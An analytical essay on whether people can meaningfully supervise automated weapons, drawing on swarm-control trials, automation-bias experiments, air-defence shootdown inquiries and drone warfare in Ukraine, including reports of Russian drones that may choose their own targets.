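*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines one team at the final exercise, at the U.S. Army's Fort Campbell. The swarm's commander worked in a closed room, out of sight of the robots, and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. A typical order was to watch a building. Software then chose suitable drones, planned their routes and could replace those with low batteries. The team also wrote whole mission plans in advance, which the commander could start in stages. On the morning official visitors came to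 watch, the opening plan had eight tasks for 91 vehicles. Half an hour later, the commander tried to send out nearly sixty vehicles with a single order.

Adams and colleagues answer the question in their paper's title with "Yes!" They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and the noise in the room. Of 12,181 estimates over 12 shifts, 377, or about 3%, were above the overload threshold.

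That answer needs several qualifications. On the visitors' morning, the commander used 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, and up to 30 of them were simulated. The study covered two commanders, both of whom had worked on the project since it began. Other people swapped batteries, watched for danger, set up the dispatch software and passed on instructions about which tasks to order. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model of a person supervising one aircraft, although the job was heavily visual. Stress, however, probably made some of the estimates too high by raising the commanders' heart rates.

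Overload was at times well above the 3% average. In the first 35 minutes of the visitors' morning, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. The longest unbroken overload, four and a quarter minutes, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to task the simulated vehicles the team had switched to. One commander felt "red lined" when having to pick each vehicle by hand because the software's choices were untrustworthy. At another point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, and the same commander recalled, "We were flying blind." The shift with the most physical vehicles, 140, produced no overload readings, but two commanders split the work and the researchers measured only one of them. Failures in the automation seem to have strained the commanders at least as much as the size of the swarm did.

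The trials also left out most of the difficulty of identifying targets. Printed square codes that a drone's camera could read easily represented enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot "neutralised" an enemy over Bluetooth. No commander had to judge whether a figure was holding a rifle. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor and the drones often lost their connection. Adams and colleagues accept that less certain identification may add to the workload. In a statement quoted in The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams called the work a first step towards getting more data and not "a final solution".

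Directing a hundred robots is therefore much less work than approving each of their actions. If each robot proposed one attack every ten minutes, the commander would receive a proposal every six seconds. A commander who is busy no more than 70% of the time could spend 4.2 seconds on each. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the commander could keep up with only 21 robots and would have no time for anything else.

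### The ironies of automation

Even with enough time, people are poorly suited to watching a machine that usually works. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives the classic explanation. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable. They then leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, and the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

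Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced plant operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge argues that after months of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Something has usually gone wrong when a person has to step in, so the job then takes more skill than normal.

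The person also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

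Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a fully alert operator. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. A soldier who approves shots proposed by sensor-fusion software is in the same position.

Better machines make some of this worse, because their operators get less practice. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the remedies engineers usually offer, such as training, procedures, design and automation, can also add to the problem.

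### Losing track of the situation

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies, and later researchers tested parts of the argument directly. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that reasons from stored knowledge), which then failed. Poor situation awareness, meaning a weak grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive thinking. If so, a person who accepts a route from a program may not know why it avoids a certain bridge, as they would if they had worked it out themselves.

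Researchers call the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. The main evidence for it is a meta-analysis by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They ranked the designs in each of 18 experiments by degree of automation, which rises when software does more of a step or takes on later steps, such as choosing an action. They then calculated how closely each outcome followed that ranking, on a scale from -1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), but also with worse performance once people had to take over after a failure (-0.34) and lower situation awareness (-0.29). The routine gain is the firmest of these results, and the loss of awareness only just reached statistical significance.

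The losses seemed most likely to appear when software went from analysing information to selecting an action. A sentry gun's software would make that change if it went from outlining a figure on the screen to recommending a shot. A soldier who sees only the outline still has to decide what to do, and so has a reason to keep thinking about the scene.

Individual experiments don't all follow the pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which tested 30 people on a simulated control task, found that they had higher awareness when software selected the options. They recovered less well from failures when the software also carried out those options.

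Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) posed a more serious challenge in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They had expert operators perform realistic tasks in a full nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test of it, but conceded that their 18 studies lacked real operators in complex settings. The trade-off is therefore well supported in laboratories, but it is uncertain whether it holds in control rooms. Based on Bainbridge's argument, the results might differ partly because professional crews who regularly practise handling failures may keep skills that laboratory volunteers never had.

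### Agreeing with a machine that is wrong

In the experiments on failure, people usually had to take over from software that had stopped working, but an operator who approves a machine's proposals works with software that is still running and sometimes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, despite available evidence to the contrary. With the sentry gun, an operator would make the first kind of mistake by shooting a deer that the software misidentified as a man, and the second by overlooking a man because no alert came.

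In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to defer to it too readily, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent also mattered.

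Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random but not the participants' knowledge of AI, and people who know a little about AI may differ from others in many ways. The experiment therefore can't establish that a short course on AI would make operators more gullible.

Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated decisions about drone strikes. More than 500 people, in a university laboratory or online, saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark, and had to say whether it had been an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, though the researchers had warned them that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, most people changed their answer, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected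 by chance.

The experiment shows that people gave substantial weight to the robot's advice without evidence that it deserved any, in a task where they believed the question was whether to kill. Changing one's mind can still be reasonable. The images went by quickly, and a person unsure of their memory has some reason to defer to an adviser who seems competent. If the robot had been right nine times in ten, deferring to it would have improved the results.

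Students and online volunteers have never trained on a weapon, worked under rules of engagement or faced an inquiry after a mistake. An experiment that lasts under an hour also can't show how trust builds over months in which nearly every alert is correct. It isn't clear whether soldiers would trust a system more or less than students do, because training could make them more sceptical and long experience of a reliable system could make them less so.

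Professional experience alone doesn't seem to prevent the bias. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 1998), airline pilots flew a simulator whose automated systems sometimes failed or gave false information. Pilots missed some failures and acted on some false alerts, and some later falsely remembered confirming signs. Those who felt personally accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though the researchers' attempts to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Cummings and Guerlain's sailors were also serving personnel, but that study measured overload and provides little evidence about whether they would have approved a wrong target. The closest test would have military crews use their own equipment for many shifts, with a few errors planted among thousands of correct proposals. Air defence accidents provide some evidence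 from real operations, but without experimental controls.

### The arithmetic of human review

Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't determine how many wrong actions go ahead. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of them wrong. These numbers and the two reviewers in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Wrong actions stopped | Sound actions stopped | Actions that go ahead | Wrong actions among them |
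|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) |
| Attentive reviewer | 20 | 38 | 942 | 30 (3.2%) |
| Deferential reviewer | 5 | 38 | 957 | 45 (4.7%) |

The attentive reviewer catches 40% of the errors and lowers the error rate from 5.0% to 3.2%, while the deferential reviewer catches 10% and lowers it to 4.7%. Refusing 43 proposals at random would stop about two wrong ones, so the deferential reviewer's judgement stops roughly three more in the thousand decisions.

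About two-thirds of even the attentive reviewer's refusals are mistaken, so whether that reviewer helps depends on the consequences of a mistaken refusal. If the proposals are strikes on buildings that will still be there tomorrow, the only consequence may be a second look. But if they are shots at incoming missiles, the 38 mistaken refusals could lead to more deaths than the 20 correct ones prevent.

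If two reviewers each caught 40% of the errors and their mistakes were unrelated, 18 of the 50 errors would still get past both. More could get through in practice, because both reviewers would probably look at the same screen and find the same errors convincing, and the second might check less carefully, assuming the first had already done so.

Review also becomes harder to do well as the software improves. Suppose better software makes only five errors in 1,000 proposals, and the attentive reviewer still catches 40% of errors and refuses 4% of sound proposals. The reviewer then stops two wrong actions and about 40 sound ones, and a commander who sees twenty needless refusals for every error caught will be tempted to ask for fewer refusals. At 20 seconds per proposal, an error also comes up once every 67 minutes on average, compared with once every 7 minutes before. That gap is longer than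 Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour for keeping watch on a quiet display.

An inspector couldn't tell from approval records which kind of reviewer a unit had. The attentive reviewer approves 94.2% of the proposals and the deferential one 95.7%, and a slightly different set of cases could easily produce that gap. The inspector would also need to know which proposals were wrong, which may take months to emerge after a real strike, or may never emerge.

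## What do shootdowns by air defence systems show?

Air defence crews usually learn within hours if they fired at the wrong aircraft, because an airliner fails to land or an ally's jet is missing. Governments often investigate, and their inquiries show how professional crews used automated weapons under real pressure.

Air defence also has a longer record than any other weapon that can fire with or without a person's approval. Designers began automating it in the 1960s because they doubted that crews could react fast enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles (Bode 2025, *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*). One result was the Phalanx, in service since the late 1970s. The French Crotale and Russian AK-630M can also track and target automatically. SIPRI estimates that 89 states operate air defence systems of some kind.

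People tend to explain a wrongful shootdown by saying either that the machine had too much authority or that the crew misread or mistrusted sound data. These explanations lead to opposite remedies, since one is to take authority away from the software and the other is for people to rely on it more.

### How crews set the authority to fire

Patriot is a mobile, ground-based American system that shoots down aircraft, drones, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its development began in the 1960s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). In semi-automatic mode, the software classifies each track and recommends which to engage, but an operator has to order the launch. In automatic mode, the software launches unless an operator stops it. Crews can also keep the launchers on standby, which prevents firing in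 either mode.

Aegis is the system that American cruisers and destroyers use to defend themselves and the ships around them. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as automated "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Aegis has four modes. In manual mode the crew carries out the engagement, and in semi-automatic mode the crew and the software share the steps. Auto SM automates more of the preparation but still requires a person to act before the ship launches a missile. The software fires by itself only in Auto-Special, while the crew watches and can intervene.

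Aegis crews control the software with doctrine statements, which are rules for what it should do with any target that meets certain conditions, such as a range of speeds and heights. Officers choose those conditions beforehand, so a captain who selects Auto-Special still commands the ship's missiles. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot among the weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. Because the list covers only capabilities, it is little help in determining which mode a crew was using on a given day.

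### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, so it could compare what the sensors recorded with what the crew said. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

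| Time (UTC) | Data the ship recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, 900 feet, code 6760 | Labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; one officer says it may be an airliner |
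| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain, Will Rogers, decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | A petty officer begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

The codes come from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a radio query and an aircraft's transponder replies. The airliner used Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share. The reported F-14 code was in Mode II, a military mode, and the airliner never sent a Mode II code. The operator had set the equipment to listen near the airport when the aircraft took off. This setting did not follow the target as it moved, and the operator left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far,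 so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

The false report of a descent is harder to explain. The petty officer's own console would have shown the altitude rising. Medical specialists who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of a threat unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have read out ranges that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers on the screen. Another crew member remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. The inquiry found that the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

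Rogers was watching a large display set up for the gunboat fight, and it could not show altitude in real time. To see the climb, someone had to notice the altitude numbers rising on a smaller console screen. Rogers left this to an air-defence adviser. The adviser had such a screen in front of him, but he relied on the spoken reports, which he testified he "had no reason to doubt", and passed them on.

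Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, said Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, once the aircraft was within about ten miles. In that time Rogers was also dealing with the gunboats, a jammed gun and a turn so sharp that books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

There is almost no evidence that the machine had too much authority. The missiles could not launch until Rogers had turned the key and others had completed a sequence of button presses, which they struggled to do. One operator pressed the button requesting a guidance radar more than 20 times before the officer responsible had finished the authorisation. Fogarty's team even concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the ship's data system had been his only source of information.

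Misreading accurate data is a much better explanation, but an incomplete one. Ships had standing guidance to label every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that without the F-14 report Rogers would still have faced a possible attacker that was approaching and ignoring warnings. Crowe also doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, whereas Crist thought that it "may have been pivotal". Both men were reviewing their own service members and approved of the decision to fire, so Crist's concession carries some weight.

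The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Some of the crew thought it was an airliner, and the captain judged that it was no threat, partly because it was emitting no fighter radar signals. The comparison isn't quite fair to Rogers, since the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading towards it. But it does show that the data available at the time supported a different judgement.

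Asking permission also added little protection. Headquarters agreed that the Vincennes could engage after a warning, but it relied on the ship's mistaken report of an F-14 and had no time to verify it.

It is unclear whether Auto-Special would have spared the airliner. The aircraft did not trigger any of the ship's automatic alerts, which suggests that the system might not have fired. But firing rules are separate from alerts, and the people who would have written those rules were working under the same guidance about aircraft from Iran.

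### The jets that Patriot took for missiles

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's software misidentified two allied jets. On 23 March, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry investigated the shootdown, and the Ministry of Defence published its findings in 2004.

As the Tornado began its descent, Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's IFF had lost power. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

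The Tornado's crew died because the Patriot crew believed their equipment, whereas in the case of Iran Air 655 people disregarded what theirs had recorded. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, and the British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Patriot crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. They also lacked the wider air picture that might have made them doubt the software's classification, because their battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

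A person approved that shot, but the crew relied on the machine to identify the target. Once it had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and nothing on their screen gave them grounds to dispute the classification. This is close to the automation bias found in laboratory experiments, although believing the classification was not obviously unreasonable when the crew had a minute to act and no IFF response from the aircraft.

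On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. U.S. Central Command concluded in 2004 that the jet had been mistaken for an Iraqi ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the crew had the software in automatic mode and the launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile appeared to be approaching, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare them, but this removed the last barrier to automatic firing and the system fired.

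On that account, this is the clearest case of a machine with too much authority, although people had set it up that way. They were relying on the standby setting to prevent firing, and someone took the system out of standby without intending to shoot. The case also shows how much can depend on whether the crew knows which mode the system is in, since the order that killed a pilot in automatic mode would have been harmless in semi-automatic.

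### The cruiser that lost track of its own side

The most recent of these cases happened over the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet.

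The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that was attacking the carrier's escorts. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarizes the Navy investigators' findings. The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing outdated returns, and the people on watch did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the radio network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had broken down repeatedly. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar aircraft overhead also had faults.

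Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the 152-page investigation, adds that the crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They had the two jets labelled "unknown". Both launches took place between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. UTC. At 11:25, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch did not give the order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

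In the published findings, the investigators attributed the shots to the captain's decision and did not suggest that Aegis fired by itself. Much of the crew's data was stale or missing, unlike on the Vincennes, where the crew misread good data. They trusted equipment that gave no sign it had failed. The investigators still judged the decision to shoot wrong, given everything the captain could have known, and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose.

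Some of the causes went back weeks. In the 45 days before the shootdown, the Gettysburg had spent only seven with the strike group whose air defence it was directing, and it had taken no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also attributes the shootdown to the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. An officer on the Vincennes did say that the aircraft might be an airliner, but Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it and the engagement went on.

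### What the two communities changed

After 1988 the Aegis community left the power to fire with captains and worked mainly on how people received and handled information. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and wanted a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the tactical picture just before a shot. Crist moved to correct the guidance to assume that every aircraft from Iran was an enemy. The Navy later funded a long research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, on how teams like Rogers's could make better decisions.

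Patriot had the opposite problem. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It called for more operator involvement and control, better IFF and a better shared picture of the air. The Army put an engineering psychologist, John Hawley, in charge of efforts to make operators more vigilant. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) looks back on that work, and Bode cites it as evidence that automation had turned operators into passive supervisors.

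Sailors after 1988 needed to check spoken reports against the machine, while Patriot operators after 2003 needed to check the machine against other information. Each lesson suited the accident that prompted it, but neither would have been enough on the Gettysburg, where the console's IFF display might be out of date. Crews there needed to know how far to trust the data at that moment, which depends on equipment reporting its own faults and on people passing those reports up the chain of command. The investigators found that people's reporting of faults up the chain had broken down as well.

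The Navy's response to the Gettysburg shootdown has involved more software work. Officials told TWZ that the IFF fault affected other ships in the fleet as well as cruisers, and that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies. They also listed 15 new training initiatives. The Navy relieved the cruiser's captain in January 2025, whereas nobody was disciplined over Iran Air 655. Much of the Gettysburg report remains blacked out, including most of the material on accountability, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the remedies address the causes.

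### Why there is no error rate for each mode

These cases can't show whether automatic fire kills more of the wrong people than fire that a person approves, because they are all failures. Bode's analysis of air defence has the same limitation. It covers three airliner shootdowns and two incidents of friendly fire, which are good evidence that a person in the loop may have little real control but don't show how often crews with the same equipment made the right decision.

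Patriot's rate of friendly fire in the 2003 war depends heavily on what one counts. The Defense Science Board task force credited Patriot with hitting nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, including one probable hit. Patriot also shot down two allied jets, so 18% of the targets it brought down were friendly. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot units. If every unit had seen every sortie, Patriot crews and software would have had about 2.5 million chances to make such a mistake, and they made it twice. Neither figure separates automatic from semi-automatic fire. Calculating an error rate for each mode would require that breakdown and the number of friendly aircraft that came within range while each mode was in use.

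Near misses seldom become public unless something else draws attention to them. In June 1988 the USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight approaching Dubai to turn, which nearly caused a collision with another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers protested and Fogarty's team then looked into it. Fogarty's report also includes a count by the American task force command in the Gulf, whose ships challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Only two of those challenges were to airliners. Navies rarely publish even that much, and a count of challenges doesn't show how often an operator nearly fired but decided against it.

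First accounts can also be badly wrong. Crowe initially said that Iran Air 655 was diving and outside its usual air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was climbing and inside the corridor. The tapes made that correction possible, and without an inquiry the first account would have gone uncorrected.

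A count of wrongful shots would also leave out failures to fire. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired at the jet. After the attack, Rogers's superiors told captains in the Gulf that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first, and Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire.

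## What happens when the link to the operator is cut or too slow?

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries worked close to their weapons, so no enemy could block their order to fire. A drone pilot sends commands by radio, which an enemy can jam. Even with a perfect link, a person may be too slow to respond to an incoming missile. These two problems are the strongest practical arguments for replacing the operator.

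The war in Ukraine has tested the argument about links for years. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Most of these drones need a continuous connection to an operator.

### How jamming cuts the link

A radio-controlled attack drone depends on two signals, one that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and one that carries video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the receiver can't pick out the signal. The pilot then loses either control of the drone or the view from its camera, depending on which signal is jammed.

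A jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, because the strength of a radio signal in open air falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 100 times as strong as the commands. When the jammer is near the target, the pilot's disadvantage grows as the drone approaches, which is when steering matters most. Hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth can also block the pilot's signal, especially when the drone dives.

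Satellite links are harder to jam, but they depend on a supplier. Ukrainian forces use Starlink, while Russian forces have lost almost all access to it, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*.

### Cable or onboard guidance

Both armies counter jamming in two main ways. One is to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable, which unwinds from a spool as the drone flies. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps clear video and can call off the attack until the last moment. The Institute for the Study of War reported that in mid-2025 Russian drones, many of them on cables, kept every road to Pokrovsk and two nearby towns under fire.

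The cable's weight shortens the flight and reduces the amount of explosives the drone can carry. The drone also can't fly farther than its cable, which can snag or break. Cable has also become expensive. The Kyiv Independent reported in May 2026 that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350.

The other answer is last-stage guidance. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and locks on to it, and software then steers it to impact even if the link fails. The Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of foam and plywood, uses a simple version. Its software follows a moving patch that contrasts with the background and has no category for "tank" or "ambulance", according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The pilot therefore still chooses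 the target, and any mistake in that choice is the pilot's.

Last-stage guidance avoids the weight of a cable, but nobody can call off the attack once the link is lost. At 30 metres a second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in about 17 seconds. A truck moving at 10 metres a second travels 170 metres in that time, perhaps into a crowded street. Better guidance lengthens the time between the pilot's decision and the strike, which would be 67 seconds if the pilot could lock on from 2 kilometres away.

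Some drones go further and look for targets themselves. The table compares the four arrangements.

| | Radio control | Fibre-optic cable | Last-stage guidance | Independent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot | Software |
| Who steers at the end | Pilot | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Effect of jamming the link | Can end the attack | None | None after the lock | None |
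| Can a person call it off? | While the link works | Until impact, unless the cable breaks | While the link works | Only if the drone has a working receiver |

### How good are the figures?

No neutral body counts drone hits in this war, and many of the available numbers come from people with a stake in them. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Both jamming and guidance have changed since then.

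Army Technology cites an unsourced report that cable-guided drones miss as much as 80% of the time. This figure and Bondar's estimate may cover different targets, distances and crews, so together they don't show that guidance is four times as good as cable. A miss can also mean that the drone never found anything worth attacking.

Ukraine's defence ministry has run a more controlled comparison, described in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. Seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six passed by hitting it at least twice. This shows that the technology works, but it's a weak measure of how often, because a drone that hits half the time would pass half the time. The published conditions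 also don't include jamming, which is the main reason for having autonomous guidance.

The ministry also says that successful strikes with AI guidance have increased tenfold since the start of 2026. It gives no starting number, and it has an interest in showing progress to its allies and suppliers. In September, an unnamed defence source told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet mid-range attack drones in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. That count covers only one drone model.

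Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of all drones that use each method. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* (2026) says, without citing a source, that 32% of Ukraine's drones and 24% of Russia's were cable-guided in April. A month later, the Kyiv Independent described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia, so it is uncertain even which side uses cable more.

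According to *Defining Autonomy*, a typical strike by one first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides on the attack. Last-stage guidance takes over only a few seconds of the pilot's work, so it may save drones without shrinking the crew much. A much smaller crew would require software that also navigates and finds targets.

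Ukraine has a pressing reason to want that, since one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. But moving operators away from the front would also protect them, and Ukraine's near-term aim is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. In late 2025, armed ground robots held front-line positions for 45 days under remote control from safe locations. Remote control leaves the decision to shoot with a person, but operating from farther away makes a reliable link even more important.

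### Drones that choose their own targets

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is the best-documented drone that reportedly selects its own targets. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence called its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" its key feature (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The V2U carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive and has an estimated range of 40 to 60 kilometres. It navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain.

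The strongest evidence comes from wreckage examined by Ukrainian specialists. V2Us from June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, and an operator could fly them by hand over a Ukrainian network, UNITED24 Media reported. Those from October and November had no modem or other outside link, but they did have an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition software, and reportedly YOLOv5, a neural network trained to detect objects in images.

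The missing modem shows that nobody was steering those later drones in flight, but it doesn't show that the drones selected their own targets. A missile can match camera images to find a building that people chose before launch, as American Tomahawks did in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons. The recognition software is better evidence that the drones selected their own targets.

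CSIS also cites an attack in May 2025, in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. It treats this as a decision by the group of drones, but an operator may have redirected them, since V2Us recovered over the next two months still had modems. CSIS also claims that the drones recognise one another by markings on their wings, but concedes that this is an inference.

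Russia has probably used a weapon that selects targets without an operator, but how often it selects the right ones is unknown. Calibre Defence sensibly points out that the weapon's autonomy depends on how well its developers trained the models. CSIS says in *Defining Autonomy* that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U.

A version of the Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think the drone was autonomous. It had no antenna for contacting an operator, it flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, and its unencrypted computer held code listing the kinds of target it could recognise. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but their article doesn't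 show the one that killed the civilians.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), people had chosen the petrol station, and the software had to find the propane tanks there. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded. Meduza calls the drone fully autonomous, but that is less clear under the American definition, because the tanks at one station could count as a specific group of targets that an operator had selected. The immediate failure also seems to have been in flying, not in recognition. A pilot with working video might have avoided the building, but might then have hit the tanks.

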